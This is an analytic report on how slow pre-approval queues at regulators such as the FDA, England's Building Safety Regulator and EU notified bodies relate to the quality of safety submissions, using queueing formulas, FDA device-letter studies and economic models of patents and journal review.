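# How slow pre-approval queues change the quality of safety submissions

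## How pre-approval queues work and how submission quality is measured

Some products cannot be sold or used until a reviewer has examined the evidence for their safety and approved them. This rule covers medicines in most countries, many medical devices, and tall residential buildings in England. The applicant prepares a submission, or file, of documents and evidence meant to show that the product is safe enough to approve. Reviewers can read only a limited number of files a year, so the rest wait in a queue. The backlog consists of files that have waited longer than the reviewer's target time.

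Slow queues and poor submissions often occur together, and applicants and reviewers tend to blame each other. If long waits lead applicants to file early and badly, faster review should improve submissions. If poor submissions take up reviewers' time, the regulator may do better to turn them away sooner. Something else, such as a new and stricter law, could also cause both the delays and the poor submissions. Governments that want to examine the most capable AI models before release would be creating the same kind of queue, and would want to know which of these causes to expect.

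### Who files, and who decides

In the United States, drug companies apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency whose own staff decide whether to approve each drug. The maker of a new drug files all its animal and human data, along with details of how the drug is made and labelled. The maker of a generic copy files a shorter application based on manufacturing quality and evidence that the copy behaves in the body like the original. New-drug applicants pay user fees, which fund reviewers in return for promised review times. According to FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the fees then covered about half the cost of new drug review.

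England's Building Safety Regulator decides whether to approve work on "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain two or more homes, a hospital or a care home. The client, who commissions the work, must get approval before building starts and is legally responsible for the application even if someone else submits it. Starting without approval is a crime, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings*.

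In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices apply to a notified body, which the European Commission's *Notified bodies* page defines as an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before sale. A manufacturer may choose any suitable body, and that body's certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU, as Ireland's regulator, the HPRA, explains in *Notified body designation and oversight*.

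### One file, from the door to a decision

When a company sends FDA an application for a new drug, FDA staff have 60 days to run a completeness check before reviewing it. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the file to be "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". An application can fail this check if it lacks a required form, an English translation, or a statement that the clinical trials followed the rules on ethics boards and informed consent.

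FDA calls this outcome "refuse to file", or "refuse to receive" for generics, and the English regulator declares the file "invalid". In each case, the reviewer rejects the file before the review begins. A new-drug applicant has 30 days to ask for a meeting and can then insist that FDA file the application "over protest" and review it anyway. A generic applicant can correct the file and resubmit it, withdraw it, or do nothing, in which case FDA may treat it as withdrawn after a year.

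A file that passes the completeness check goes to a team of physicians, chemists, pharmacologists, statisticians and others, who check whether the company's studies support its claims. They work to a deadline that the regulator has promised, or is obliged, to meet. Under the US regulation, the review period for a new drug starts 60 days after the file arrives, when the completeness check is over, and lasts 180 days unless the two sides agree to change it. FDA's fee agreements set separate targets, which in 2005 were ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one, to be met for 90% of files. The English regulator has 12 weeks for a new building and 8 for work on an existing one. The 12 weeks start on the day the file arrives, under the regulation on *Building control approval applications for HRB work or stage of HRB work* (HRB stands for higher-risk building). The English completeness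 check therefore uses up review time, unlike the American one, which makes the two regulators' punctuality hard to compare.

Reviewers ask applicants questions during the review. FDA's reviewers should tell the company promptly about easily corrected faults, so that it can fix them before the deadline, and keep major scientific objections for the end. England's Building Safety Regulator expects some reply to a request within 48 hours, treats a working week of silence as a failure to respond, and repeats a request only once before deciding, according to its *Criteria for validating, approving or rejecting building control applications*.

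At the end of a review, FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" that lists the faults. Either outcome ends one review cycle. After a letter, the company can withdraw, ask for a hearing, or fix the faults and resubmit, which starts another cycle of two or six months, depending on how FDA classes the resubmission. The return rate is the share of cycles that end with the file going back to the applicant. Notified bodies follow a similar process. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), they must check that the application is complete and that their own designation covers the device, then sign an agreement with the manufacturer before starting the assessment.

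### The arithmetic of waiting

Two textbook formulas connect the return rate to the length of the queue. Let *u* be utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that work takes up, and let *r* be the return rate. For a single team that takes files in order:

average wait per pass = *u* / (1 − *u*) × length of one review

average passes per file = 1 / (1 − *r*)

Every file needs one review pass, a fraction *r* need a second, and a fraction *r*² need a third, so the average number of passes per file is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). At utilisation *u*, there are on average *u*/(1 − *u*) files ahead of a new one, including the one under review. Each takes one review's length to clear, so the average wait is one review at 50% utilisation, four at 80%, and nineteen at 95%.

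Suppose a team needs 4 weeks per pass, so that it can complete 13 passes a year, and 6 new files arrive each year.

| Return rate | Passes per file | Passes needed a year | Utilisation | Average wait per pass | Total time with the reviewer, per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6 | 46% | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 20% | 1.25 | 7.5 | 58% | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 40% | 1.67 | 10 | 77% | 13 weeks | 29 weeks |
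| 50% | 2 | 12 | 92% | 48 weeks | 104 weeks |

Every row has the same number of applicants and the same reviewer speed. Raising the return rate from 20% to 50% adds only 60% to the work, but the wait grows about ninefold because the team has almost no slack left. At a return rate just under 54%, the files need all 13 passes, and above that the queue grows for as long as the rate stays that high.

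These figures assume that files arrive at random, not in bunches, and that review times vary a lot around their average. If every review took exactly 4 weeks, the wait would be roughly half as long. The figures also assume that a returned file goes to the back of the queue, takes as long to review as a new one, and is just as likely to be returned again. They are long-run averages, which a team starting with no backlog at 92% utilisation would take years to reach. Real regulators break most of these assumptions. For example, FDA's shorter clocks for resubmissions suggest that a second review takes less time than a first, which would make returns less damaging than the table implies. Even so, returns still add much more to waits when reviewers have no time to spare than when they do.

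The formulas also leave out the time applicants spend on repairs, which can account for most of the delay. FDA's *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program* covers devices that companies can sell in the US after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA was meeting its targets by deciding 90% of these submissions within 90 days, but the total time to a decision kept rising. FDA stopped the clock whenever it asked for more information, and companies were taking longer and longer to answer.

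In the table, *r* is a fixed input. If applicants file worse submissions when the wait is long, then *r* rises with the wait, the wait rises with *r*, and a modest delay can grow into a large one. Whether applicants behave this way can't be determined from the arithmetic.

### What makes a file poor

The same device study explicitly defines a poor file. FDA staff who had not reviewed the files sorted the faults described in 100 of the letters that the agency sent in September 2010. They called a file poor if it had at least one of six faults: an inadequate device description, contradictions about the device or its use, problems with the stated use, failure to follow current guidance without explanation, no performance tests, or no clinical data where FDA required them. By that definition, 83 of the 100 files were poor. The six faults occurred 146 times in all, about one and a half per file.

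This definition is deliberately narrow. The staff found performance testing that was present but inadequate in 52 files, and did not count it. "Poor" here means that material was missing or muddled, so a well-organized file with weak science could pass. The 83% also covers only applications that had received a letter. About a fifth of the applications in that period had not, and if all of those were sound, about two thirds of all applications would be poor.

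A list of faults also doesn't show what caused them, which matters when studying the effects of delay. A *thin* file lacks required evidence, like the 14 in the sample with no clinical data where FDA wanted some. The applicant may not have known the rules or may have hoped to avoid the expense, and neither reason need involve the queue. A *rushed* file is one the applicant sent before it was ready. The 22 files that described the device or its use inconsistently may have been rushed, though carelessness would produce the same inconsistencies.

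A *gamed* file is one that the applicant has shaped to exploit the rules. The kind that matters most for queues is place-holding, which means filing an unfinished submission to secure a position and completing it while waiting. FDA saw something related when some companies answered a request for test results by promising to run the tests. Such a promise keeps the file open, although the companies' motive is unknown.

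A *stale* file was good enough when the applicant sent it but became outdated in the queue because standards or the product changed. Delay causes this directly, without any choice by the applicant. The 24 files in the sample that departed from current guidance probably aren't stale, since none had waited much more than three months. A file can belong to more than one of these groups, and place-holding will usually produce a file that is both gamed and thin.

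### Four measures and how they mislead

Refusals at intake are the easiest sign of submission quality to count, but they depend as much on how the regulator checks files as on the files themselves. A regulator that tightens its check will report more refusals even if applicants have changed nothing. A low refusal rate can also hide incomplete submissions, as it does in Europe. By February 2026 notified bodies had refused only 989 of 31,902 device applications, about 3%, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), but only 14 of the 52 bodies estimated that more than half of their submissions arrived complete. The bodies evidently ask for the missing parts of most incomplete files instead of refusing them. Incompleteness accounted for a quarter of the reasons for refusal, behind devices outside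 the body's remit. The running total of refusals once fell from 1,157 to 918 because some bodies had changed how they counted.

The first-cycle approval rate is the share of reviewed files that the regulator approves on the first pass. It depends on both the quality of the files and the strictness of the reviewers. In its white paper, FDA cited a steady first-cycle rate as evidence that its standards had not slipped, but that follows only if the applications had not changed either. The rate is also noisy when there are few files. FDA received between 8 and 18 priority new drugs a year from 1993 to 2004, so in a year with 8, a single file could move the rate by about twelve points. A regulator can also raise the rate by accepting files with gaps. The English regulator, for example, may approve a file "with requirements" and let the applicant supply minor details later.

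An approval rate can also leave out files that were invalid or withdrawn. For April to June 2026, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported 237 decisions on internal works in higher-risk buildings and an approval rate of 73%. In the same quarter, 299 such files were invalid or withdrawn. Counting all of those as failures would lower the rate to about 32%. That is too harsh, since some applicants will have corrected and resubmitted their files, but 73% clearly overstates the chance that a file sent to the regulator was approved.

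Counting faults per file gives more detail but has the same weakness, because reviewers write the list of faults. Device makers had complained that FDA kept asking for things it had never asked for before. When the agency checked, it found inappropriate requests in 8 of the 100 letters, though it said those letters also raised many legitimate faults. FDA was judging its own work during a dispute about who was to blame, so 8% is perhaps best read as a minimum. Even so, unreasonable requests would have to be several times as common to account for the 83%.

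The number of cycles per file is the measure closest to the *r* in the formula. FDA looked at 134 device files that had received a second letter. In 66% of them the company had not fully answered the first letter, in 63% its answer had raised a new issue, and in 4% FDA had missed something the first time (the groups overlap). But the number of cycles also depends on the reviewer's habits. If a reviewer settles a small point by telephone, the clock does not stop and no new cycle begins. By FDA's account, in 125 of the 134 cases the agency could have turned the device down but sent a second letter to give the company another chance, so a harsher agency would have recorded fewer cycles from the same files.

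### What would show that delay causes poor files

Long waits and poor files can occur together even when no applicant reacts to the queue, as the worked example shows, so finding both does not show that applicants submit worse files because of the wait. The evidence has to come from the order of events. If the wait does affect quality, then after waits lengthen for an unrelated reason, such as a loss of reviewers, quality should fall among the files that applicants prepare once they know about the longer wait. Files already in the queue may go stale but should not otherwise get worse. Quality should recover when waits shorten again.

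England came close to the first step in spring 2024, when two large private firms could no longer oversee building work under transitional arrangements and their cases passed to the regulator. Decisions then slowed, according to *How to prepare quality gateway two applications* by Hope-Collins (2025), who leads on operational policy for the regulator. But the transfer also changed the mix of files, which makes it a somewhat weaker experiment.

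Most real cases fail the last condition, that nothing else that could affect measured quality changes at the same time. A new standard, a stricter completeness check or a wave of inexperienced applicants can each lower measured quality while waits are growing. In a young regime, a recovery in quality may not be due to the queue either, because applicants learn from their rejections and would improve with practice anyway. The best safeguard is to have the same people grade old and new files against one list without knowing the dates. A comparison group would also help, ideally applicants who face the same rules and a shorter queue. FDA's six-month and ten-month tracks are not a clean comparison, because the agency puts drugs on the faster track for offering significant advances, so the files differ from the start.

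Deadlines outside the queue can also affect submissions in ways that look like effects of the queue. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July 2026 to 34 in August and 64 in September, then dropped to 6 in October. A new levy on developments came into force on 1 October. If the September applications turn out to be worse than usual, the levy will be a likelier cause than a long queue.

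## The case that slow queues produce worse submissions

Applicants and regulators have both argued that slow review makes submissions worse. David Kessler, who headed FDA when drug companies began paying user fees, credited the fees with forcing companies to submit better data the first time, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA User Fees Have Helped Improve New Drug Review* (1994). FDA had by then cleared 90% of its backlog. In FDA's *Performance Report* (1996), Kessler wrote that "the quality of these submissions is greatly improved", and the agency cited a drop in refusals to file from 34 to 6 over three years. Generic-drug makers and English housing associations have complained that their regulators' delays and silence caused many of the faults in their files.

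Kessler credited more than speed, though. Woodcock and Junod report in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an FDA history of the fees, that the 1992 agreement also required companies to file complete applications and FDA to send back complete lists of faults, and that the agency doubled its review staff. Any of these changes could have improved the files. The case for speed therefore depends on showing how a wait would change what an applicant submits. There are five plausible ways, and each should show up differently in the records.

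### Filing early to hold a place

Woodcock and Junod write that before the fees, drug companies counted on FDA being slow and used the delay to finish their applications. Some left blank pages for the results of studies still running. "We accepted half-baked NDAs [new drug applications] that evolved", a former deputy in FDA's drug center recalled.

A slow queue gives companies an incentive to submit unfinished files. Suppose a file needs 12 more weeks of work. The company can finish it before joining the queue, or submit it now and finish it while waiting.

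| Queue and rules | Finish first: weeks until review starts | File now: weeks until review starts | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-week queue, regulator accepts additions | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| 4-week queue, regulator accepts additions | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 40-week queue, regulator refuses unfinished files within a week and they lose their place | 52 | 52 | 0 |

When the regulator accepts additions, the applicant saves the length of the queue or the time needed to finish the work, whichever is shorter. The second row uses an assumption favorable to the applicant, that a reviewer who reaches the file in week 4 will hold it until week 12. A less patient reviewer would send it back, and the applicant would gain nothing.

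Submitting an unfinished file to hold a place in the queue is therefore worthwhile only when the wait is long, and the longer the wait, the less finished the file can be. A company can save at most 4 weeks this way in a 4-week queue, but in a 40-week queue, a company with 40 weeks of work left can save all 40.

The argument also depends on companies being allowed to amend their files after submission. If the regulator judges each file as it stood on arrival, an early place in the queue is useless to a company whose studies are still running.

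Finally, companies must lose little when a file is refused. FDA now makes refusal fairly expensive for generic drug companies. A company that repairs a refused file gets a new submission date and pays a new fee, according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions How GDUFA Affects Abbreviated New Drug Application ANDA Submissions*. It also forfeits a quarter of the old fee, or $89,562 for fiscal 2026, according to Lachman Consultants' *More from AAMs GRxBiosims Meeting* (2025). During the debates before the 1992 law, the US health department suggested reviewing each new drug application once for free and charging for later reviews, to encourage complete files. Officials conceded that FDA itself often asked for new data, so some companies would have paid for the agency's own requests.

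The timing of the completeness check matters as much as the penalty. If the regulator accepts additions and takes 20 weeks to check a file that needed 12 more weeks of work, the applicant will have finished the file by then and the regulator will have no reason to refuse it. Such a delay is quite possible. In August 2014, more than 1,100 generic drug applications were waiting for the FDA's completeness check alone, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* (2018), the record of a January 2016 hearing.

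Generic drug makers had also been filing incomplete applications to hold a place in the queue, then adding the missing parts during review. Pink Sheet's *ANDA Refuse-to-Receive Challenges Become More Common* (2015) reported that FDA tightened its completeness check after the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 to stop this practice. The wait wasn't the companies' only reason to file early, since a new application fee was also approaching, according to Pink Sheet's *As GDUFA Launch Nears, Is Sitting In The Backlog More Appealing?*

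A company that games the queue by filing early to hold a place submits a thin file, but the file may be adequate by the time a reviewer opens it. If the company finishes in time, the main losers are the applicants who finished before it but joined the queue behind it. Reviewers suffer when the company doesn't finish or keeps changing the file. Woodcock and Junod describe companies that sent the promised results together with new studies for two entirely new uses of the drug.

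If place-holding is common, new files should mostly lack things that take time to produce, such as finished studies, and companies should send many unrequested additions before review begins. The effect should also fade within months of the wait shortening or the regulator banning additions, because companies would only need to change the timing of their filings, without learning anything new.

### Files that go out of date

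In January 2016 the generic drug industry's trade association complained that FDA was calling applications "poor quality" for falling short of standards it had updated while they sat in the backlog. Gaugh wrote in *Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA* that some of these applications were three to four years old. The association estimated that the median approval time had risen from 30 months to 48 since 2011. Gaugh added that FDA had never defined a good-quality application, which made its criticism hard to test.

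At the hearing that day, Senator Bill Cassidy raised the complaint with Janet Woodcock, then director of FDA's drug center, and asked whether FDA told waiting applicants when a standard changed. Woodcock said the agency tried to, and was issuing more guidance, including detailed instructions for individual products. She also said that some companies had pasted in portions of the wrong application, a fault unrelated to changing standards. Neither side gave a count of outdated files, so the size of the problem is unknown.

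Staleness depends more clearly on the wait. If there is a 10% chance each year that FDA changes a standard that matters to a given drug, about 3% of files will go stale in three months and about 34% in four years. The 10% is only an illustration, but at any constant rate of change, many more files will go stale over years than over months.

Stale files should have faults only where the rules have changed since they were filed, and should pass if graded against the standards in force when they arrived. Measured quality should also fall for a while as a regulator clears its backlog, because the oldest files are being decided then. A regulator could prevent much of this by inviting applicants to update their files while they wait, but that would also encourage them to file early just to hold a place in the queue.

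Files can also miss a standard for reasons that faster decisions would not fix. In England, some owners of high-rise buildings applied for a building assessment certificate, which covers the management of occupied towers, before the regulator had published its guidance and marking criteria. G15's *Industry and Regulators Lords Select Committee Inquiry into the Building Safety Regulator* (2025), which collects the views of eleven large London housing associations, blames the late guidance for inconsistent applications.

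### Lessons that arrive late

Applicants learn what reviewers want partly from rejections. Suppose a developer submits a new file every nine weeks and makes the same mistake each time until a decision points it out. It will repeat the mistake once if decisions take 12 weeks and four times if they take 40.

G15's members reported that some applications to build or alter high-rise buildings took 40 weeks or more, and that the regulator often pointed out missing information only after weeks or months. One housing association waited seven months for a decision on replacing cladding and then got a rejection with little explanation. The regulator also published no feedback from earlier applications, so developers couldn't learn from one another's mistakes.

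Members also said that inspectors disagreed about how much detail to require. Some inspectors asked for drawings of the steel reinforcement, which designers don't normally produce until later. If inspectors apply different standards, an applicant learns only one inspector's view from a quick rejection, so this part of the complaint is more about consistency than speed.

A regulator can even clear its backlog faster while giving slower feedback. Craig Wheeler, then chairman of the generic industry's trade association, told Pharmaceutical Executive that before the 2012 law an FDA chemist with a question would phone the company, but afterwards the agency waited until it had reviewed every part of the file and sent one letter. The number of these letters rose from 40 or 50 a year to between 1,600 and 1,800. Wheeler said this was because Congress judged the agency by its formal actions, which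 didn't include phone calls.

Woodcock told the senators that the agreement with the industry had called for single letters, and that FDA began sending questions as they arose when companies asked it to. The agency sent more than 4,700 such requests in fiscal 2015. For new drugs, FDA had promised complete lists of faults so that it could no longer report them piecemeal. Applicants evidently want the list to be both early and complete, and a busy reviewer may have to choose between the two.

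Slow learning produces thin files from applicants who are trying to comply. If it is happening, an applicant should repeat the same faults in every file it sends before its first decision, and then stop. New entrants should also do worse than companies that have already been through the process, although that would be somewhat true even with a short queue. Unlike place-holding, slow learning would continue for a while after the queue shortened, because applicants would still have to receive their decisions and prepare new files.

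### Reviewers too busy to advise

Applicants could avoid many mistakes by asking questions before they file, but an overloaded regulator has little time to answer. Before the 1992 law, FDA couldn't staff even the meetings it was required to hold, and companies came to regard a meeting as a privilege, according to Woodcock and Junod. The generics office had backlogs of both applications and written questions from companies developing drugs. The average generic needed about four review cycles. By 2016, FDA and the industry were discussing a way to settle difficult questions before filing.

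If advice isn't available, an application becomes a way of asking for it. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) argues that researchers submit incomplete papers to AI conferences to get reviews they can use to improve the work. The paper gives no count to support this claim about motives, but the strategy is sensible for anyone who can get a free review and can't get advice another way.

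Some evidence suggests that advice helps. At the completeness check, FDA refused 8.33% of the 1,057 generic applications submitted in fiscal 2018 and 4.7% of the 808 submitted in fiscal 2021. RAPS's *FDA official discusses common deficiencies* reports that Peter Enos, an FDA reviewer, attributed the drop to more openness, better filing practices and better communication with applicants. But the number of applications also fell by almost a quarter, and if weaker applicants dropped out, the refusal rate would have fallen without any advice.

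Files that suffer from a lack of advice should be weak on points the written guidance leaves open and sound where it is clear. Applicants who got a meeting should submit better files than those who didn't, though careful companies are also more likely to ask for a meeting. Quality should rise and fall with the time reviewers have for advice, even if the wait doesn't change. By 2002, FDA's shorter deadlines for new drugs were making it harder for reviewers to give early feedback, so a regulator that speeds up by cutting back on advice may get worse files.

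A lack of advice is not always due to overload. England's regulator regards itself as an approval body that doesn't advise. G15's members accepted the reason for this, since the private inspectors who used to do the job had created conflicts of interest by mixing advice with approval. The members still asked for more discussion before filing.

### Checks too weak to deter

Overloaded reviewers may also check less carefully, which would make a poor file worth submitting. Economists have worked this out most fully for patents. In *Patent Office in innovation policy*, Caillaud and Duchêne (2009) noted that American patent applications rose from 175,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in 2005, which they attributed to court decisions that widened what could be patented. They asked how the resulting overload at the patent office affects firms' research and their decisions to apply.

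In their model, each firm decides how much to spend on research and ends up with an invention that it knows to be either good enough for a patent or too obvious. A patent is worth *v* and applying costs a fee *f*. The examiner looks for earlier work that would show the invention to be obvious, and misses it with probability *h*. The important assumption is that *h* rises with the number of applications, because examiners have less time for each one. Good inventions always get their patents, so their owners apply whenever *v* is more than *f*. The owner of an obvious invention applies if

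*h* × *v* > *f*

This example uses the paper's reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and the fee is 30. Examiners miss relevant earlier work 10% of the time when only good inventions come in, and 50% of the time when everyone applies and they have less time to check. When few apply, an obvious invention has an expected return of 10, which is less than the fee, so its owner doesn't apply and examiners still have time to check. When everyone applies, the expected return is 50, so owners of obvious inventions keep applying and the office stays crowded. Either situation can therefore persist with the same fee, standard and number of firms.

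Firms also do less research in the crowded state, because a good invention is worth only 50 more than an obvious one, which has an even chance of a patent anyway. In the quiet state, a good invention earns 70 after the fee and an obvious one earns nothing. Caillaud and Duchêne found that firms nevertheless make higher profits in the crowded state, so an industry may not push to end the crowding.

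A fee above 50 would rule out the crowded state in this example, but it would also cut the reward for a good invention. A penalty for rejected applications works better. A penalty above 40 would make applying with an obvious invention unprofitable on average, even in a crowded office, and good applicants would never pay it because examiners in the model never reject them.

The model is static, so it can't show how an office moves from one state to the other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models scientific publishing, found in simulations with illustrative numbers that a temporary reward for careful reviewing could push a system into its good state, where careful reviewing kept spreading after the reward ended. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) modelled the same loop at journals, where less accurate reviews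 encourage more authors to take a chance on submitting. They emphasise that the loop magnifies a surge in submissions and makes it last longer.

For these models to support the view that delay harms quality, a busy regulator must respond by checking less. In Caillaud and Duchêne's model nobody waits, and overload leads only to mistakes. A safety regulator that kept its standards and let the queue grow would not set off the loop. The FDA before the fees looks more like this kind of regulator, since critics accused it of being too slow and cautious, and Kessler insisted that it didn't lower its standards after the fees began.

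The model also assumes that every mistake favours the applicant. Scott Tomsky, an executive at the generic maker Teva, told a 2015 workshop that half of all challenges to FDA's refusals succeeded, sometimes because the reviewer had overlooked data in the file. When FDA wrongly refuses good applications, companies have less reason to prepare them.

The resulting files would be gamed, meaning that applicants knew they were weak and hoped nobody would look closely. They would be hard to spot in the usual measures, because hurried reviewers would approve many of them on the first pass. Better signs would be a sudden rise in applications and more products failing after approval. If the system really has two states, both signs should persist after the original cause of the overload has gone.

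### The objection that waiting gives time to polish

A long wait could also improve submissions by giving applicants time to work on their files, but only if the regulator accepts additions after filing. A long queue doesn't reduce the delay from extra work before filing, since each added week of preparation postpones the decision by a week whether the wait is 4 weeks or 40.

If the regulator accepts additions after filing, some files will be better by the time a reviewer opens them. A drug maker can add another year of data on how well its product keeps, for example. But the company could have had the same data by finishing the work before it filed, so filing early mostly gains it an earlier place in the queue.

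Some of the additions arrived after review had begun. An FDA official told Woodcock and Junod that a disorderly application could easily drag out a review for six or seven years. Different divisions reviewed different parts at different times, and one might reject a drug for one use while others were still considering it for another. Their history also describes FDA setting files aside for long periods without explanation, so the companies' additions can't account for all of those years.

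## The rival cases: weak submissions cause the delay, or waiting deters them

Regulators usually blame applicants for the delay. They say that applicants send poor files, which reviewers have to return, and that the repeat reviews take time from the rest of the queue, as in the earlier example of a rising return rate. England's building regulator has made this complaint about developers. A few economists reject both this account and the one that blames regulators. They argue that a long wait deters hopeless submissions, so a faster reviewer would receive more files and worse ones.

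The best evidence for the regulators' view is FDA's 2011 study of 510(k) devices, the source of the six-fault definition of a poor file.

### What FDA found in its own letters

Device makers had sponsored reports accusing FDA of "changing the game" after companies had filed. FDA responded by examining the letters its reviewers send to stop the clock and ask for more information. Staff first sampled 100 letters that the main device office had sent in two weeks of September 2010, out of 575 it sent about files received since late June. They then sampled 134 applications that had each received at least two letters, to find out why files were going through more rounds. The main device office handled 98 of these applications, and the office responsible for laboratory tests handled the other 36.

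FDA graded the first letters for the 98 files the same way as the 100 and found 82% of the files poor, compared with 83% in the first sample. About half of each group lacked an adequate description of the device (52 of 100 and 47 of 98). The second group had more faults per file, as one would expect of files that needed two letters. Of its files, 59% departed from guidance or a recognized standard without explanation, compared with 24% in the first group.

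The missing descriptions are the strongest part of FDA's case. A company knows what its own device does, so neither a long queue nor a new standard is a good excuse for failing to describe it. The same applies to the 22 files in the first sample that gave contradictory information about the device or its use.

The second letters mostly followed incomplete answers to the first. Some companies skipped a question, and others sent something different from what FDA had requested without explaining why. Of the 85 answers that raised a new issue, 58 were also incomplete. But 18 of the 85 contained test results that pointed to a problem with the device's design or function, and a regulator that eliminated second rounds would miss some of these problems.

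### What the letters can't show

The graders FDA chose had not reviewed the files, but they were FDA staff and worked from the letters. If a reviewer had wrongly complained that a description was inadequate, a grader would probably have counted the complaint as a fault. The 83% therefore reflects what reviewers objected to more than what companies sent.

Every file in the sample had also already received a letter, so the rate for all files was probably nearer two thirds. For the second sample, FDA started with 930 applications that had received two letters, dropped the 297 it had not yet decided, and took the most recent of the rest. This selection left out many of the slowest cases, which may have had the worst files or the hardest questions.

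FDA's count of eight letters with inappropriate requests also understates how often companies faced new demands. Four more letters asked for a kind of data that FDA had not previously requested for that type of device, and FDA judged those requests justified. Some of the justified requests were missing from the published guidance because FDA had not updated it. One kind of inappropriate request was for the data behind a standard government form that was meant to spare companies from sending those data. Companies can't anticipate a new request, whether or not it is justified, so 12% is a better measure than 8% of how often applicants couldn't have known what to send.

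The largest gap is that both samples come from about a single year. FDA concluded that poor files were the main reason the number of rounds had been increasing since 2002, but it graded no files from 2002. If two thirds of the files were also poor in 2002, poor quality can explain why FDA sent so many letters but not why it sent more each year.

### An outside check on the trend

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the same program the following year. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) used FDA's records of every 510(k) file but did not grade the files, so it is a check on timing but not quality.

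| 510(k) files, by fiscal year of filing | Earlier year | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average FDA review time, with the clock running | 75 days (2003) | 71 days |
| Average total time to a final decision | 100 days (2005) | 161 days |
| Review cycles per file | 1.47 (2003) | 2.04 |
| Cleared on the first cycle | 54% (2003) | 20% |
| Cleared in the end | 87.9% (2005) | 75.1% |

FDA could keep meeting its targets because the targets exclude days when the clock is stopped, which averaged 90 per file in 2010. FDA blamed both slower replies from companies and the growing number of rounds.

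GAO's averages allow a rough estimate of how much the number and length of pauses each contributed to the growth. The average file in 2010 went through 2.04 cycles, so it paused about once, for about 87 days. In 2003 the average file paused 0.47 times and took slightly more than 100 days in all, so the average pause lasted at least 53 days. Pauses therefore became more than twice as common and at most about two thirds longer. The averages cover slightly different sets of files, but most of the growth seems to have come from FDA asking more often, with slower replies adding to it.

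FDA's own review time barely changed while the number of cycles rose, so its reviewers spent about 35 days on each cycle in 2010, down from 51 in 2003. Second passes may be shorter than first ones. Reviewers may also have been stopping sooner and sending a letter. Two groups GAO interviewed suspected reviewers had become more risk-averse, or were sending letters to stop the clock and meet their targets. FDA officials said the only alternative to a letter was to reject the file. That may be true of a file with a serious gap, but FDA could settle small points by phone or email without stopping the clock, and it later admitted that its reviewers did so inconsistently.

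Poor applications alone are unlikely to explain the fall in first-cycle clearances from 54% to 20%. Companies would have had to become much worse at writing applications in seven years, while the number of applications stayed about the same. It is more likely that reviewers were asking for more, devices were becoming more complicated, or both. The rate of final clearance also fell, so reviewers were not merely asking more questions before approving the same devices.

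FDA had partly reached this view itself. Two internal assessments in August 2010 found that the biggest problem with device review was unpredictability. FDA's *Medical Device Pre-Market Programs* (2011), published three months after the study of letters, still listed many causes: staff turnover almost double that in FDA's drug and biologics centers, insufficient training and guidance, a growing workload, and unnecessary or inconsistent demands for data from reviewers. Poor submissions came last, though FDA didn't say the order was a ranking.

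The device evidence supports only a narrower version of the regulators' view, that poor files lengthened the process for the companies that sent them. Neither FDA nor GAO showed that these files lengthened the wait for anyone else, and from fiscal 2005 to 2010 FDA reviewed more than 90% of each year's files within 90 days. The same figures are hard to reconcile with the view that slow review makes files worse, because first-cycle clearances fell sharply without any slowdown in FDA's own work.

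### Waiting as a price

The idea that waiting is useful comes mainly from research on economics journals. Authors may send a paper to only one journal at a time and often wait months for an answer. Leslie (2005) points out in *Are delays in academic publishing necessary?* that if submitting involved no delay or other significant drawback, every author should start at the most prestigious journal and work down until one accepts. The best journals would then have to referee nearly every paper.

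Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, estimated in dollars what an author gains and loses by trying a better journal first. A paper in one of the ten best journals raised an American professor's salary by about 3%, and a paper in the next rank raised it by about 1.7%. For a professor earning $90,000 with 30 years left to work, the raises have present values of $37,165 and $21,060, a difference of $16,105. Submitting to the better journal first costs about $25 in time, a typical fee of $50, and, if the wait is four months, $510 from postponing the smaller raise.

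Suppose an author is sure of acceptance at a second-rank journal and is deciding whether to try one top journal first. By these figures, trying the top journal first costs $330 if it takes two months, $585 if it takes four and $1,605 if it takes a year.

| Chance of acceptance at the top journal | Expected gain | 2-month wait | 4-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $483 | submits | stays away | stays away |
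| 8% | $1,288 | submits | submits | stays away |
| 40% | $6,442 | submits | submits | submits |

Authors submit strong papers however long the wait, and a longer wait deters the weakest submissions first. In Azar's fuller calculation, an author can try ten top journals in turn, and submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 2.3% with a two-month wait, 4.5% with four months and 7.1% with six.

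Azar estimates that refereeing a paper takes about $600 worth of other people's time, and the author pays for very little of it. He calculated that halving the wait from four months to two could double submissions to a typical top journal, from about 630 papers a year to about 1,260. Nearly all the added papers would have less than a 5% chance of acceptance. The size of the increase depends on a guess about how many such papers exist, but an increase is plausible. Since each journal would also reject more papers, the average paper might go through more journals and be published no sooner.

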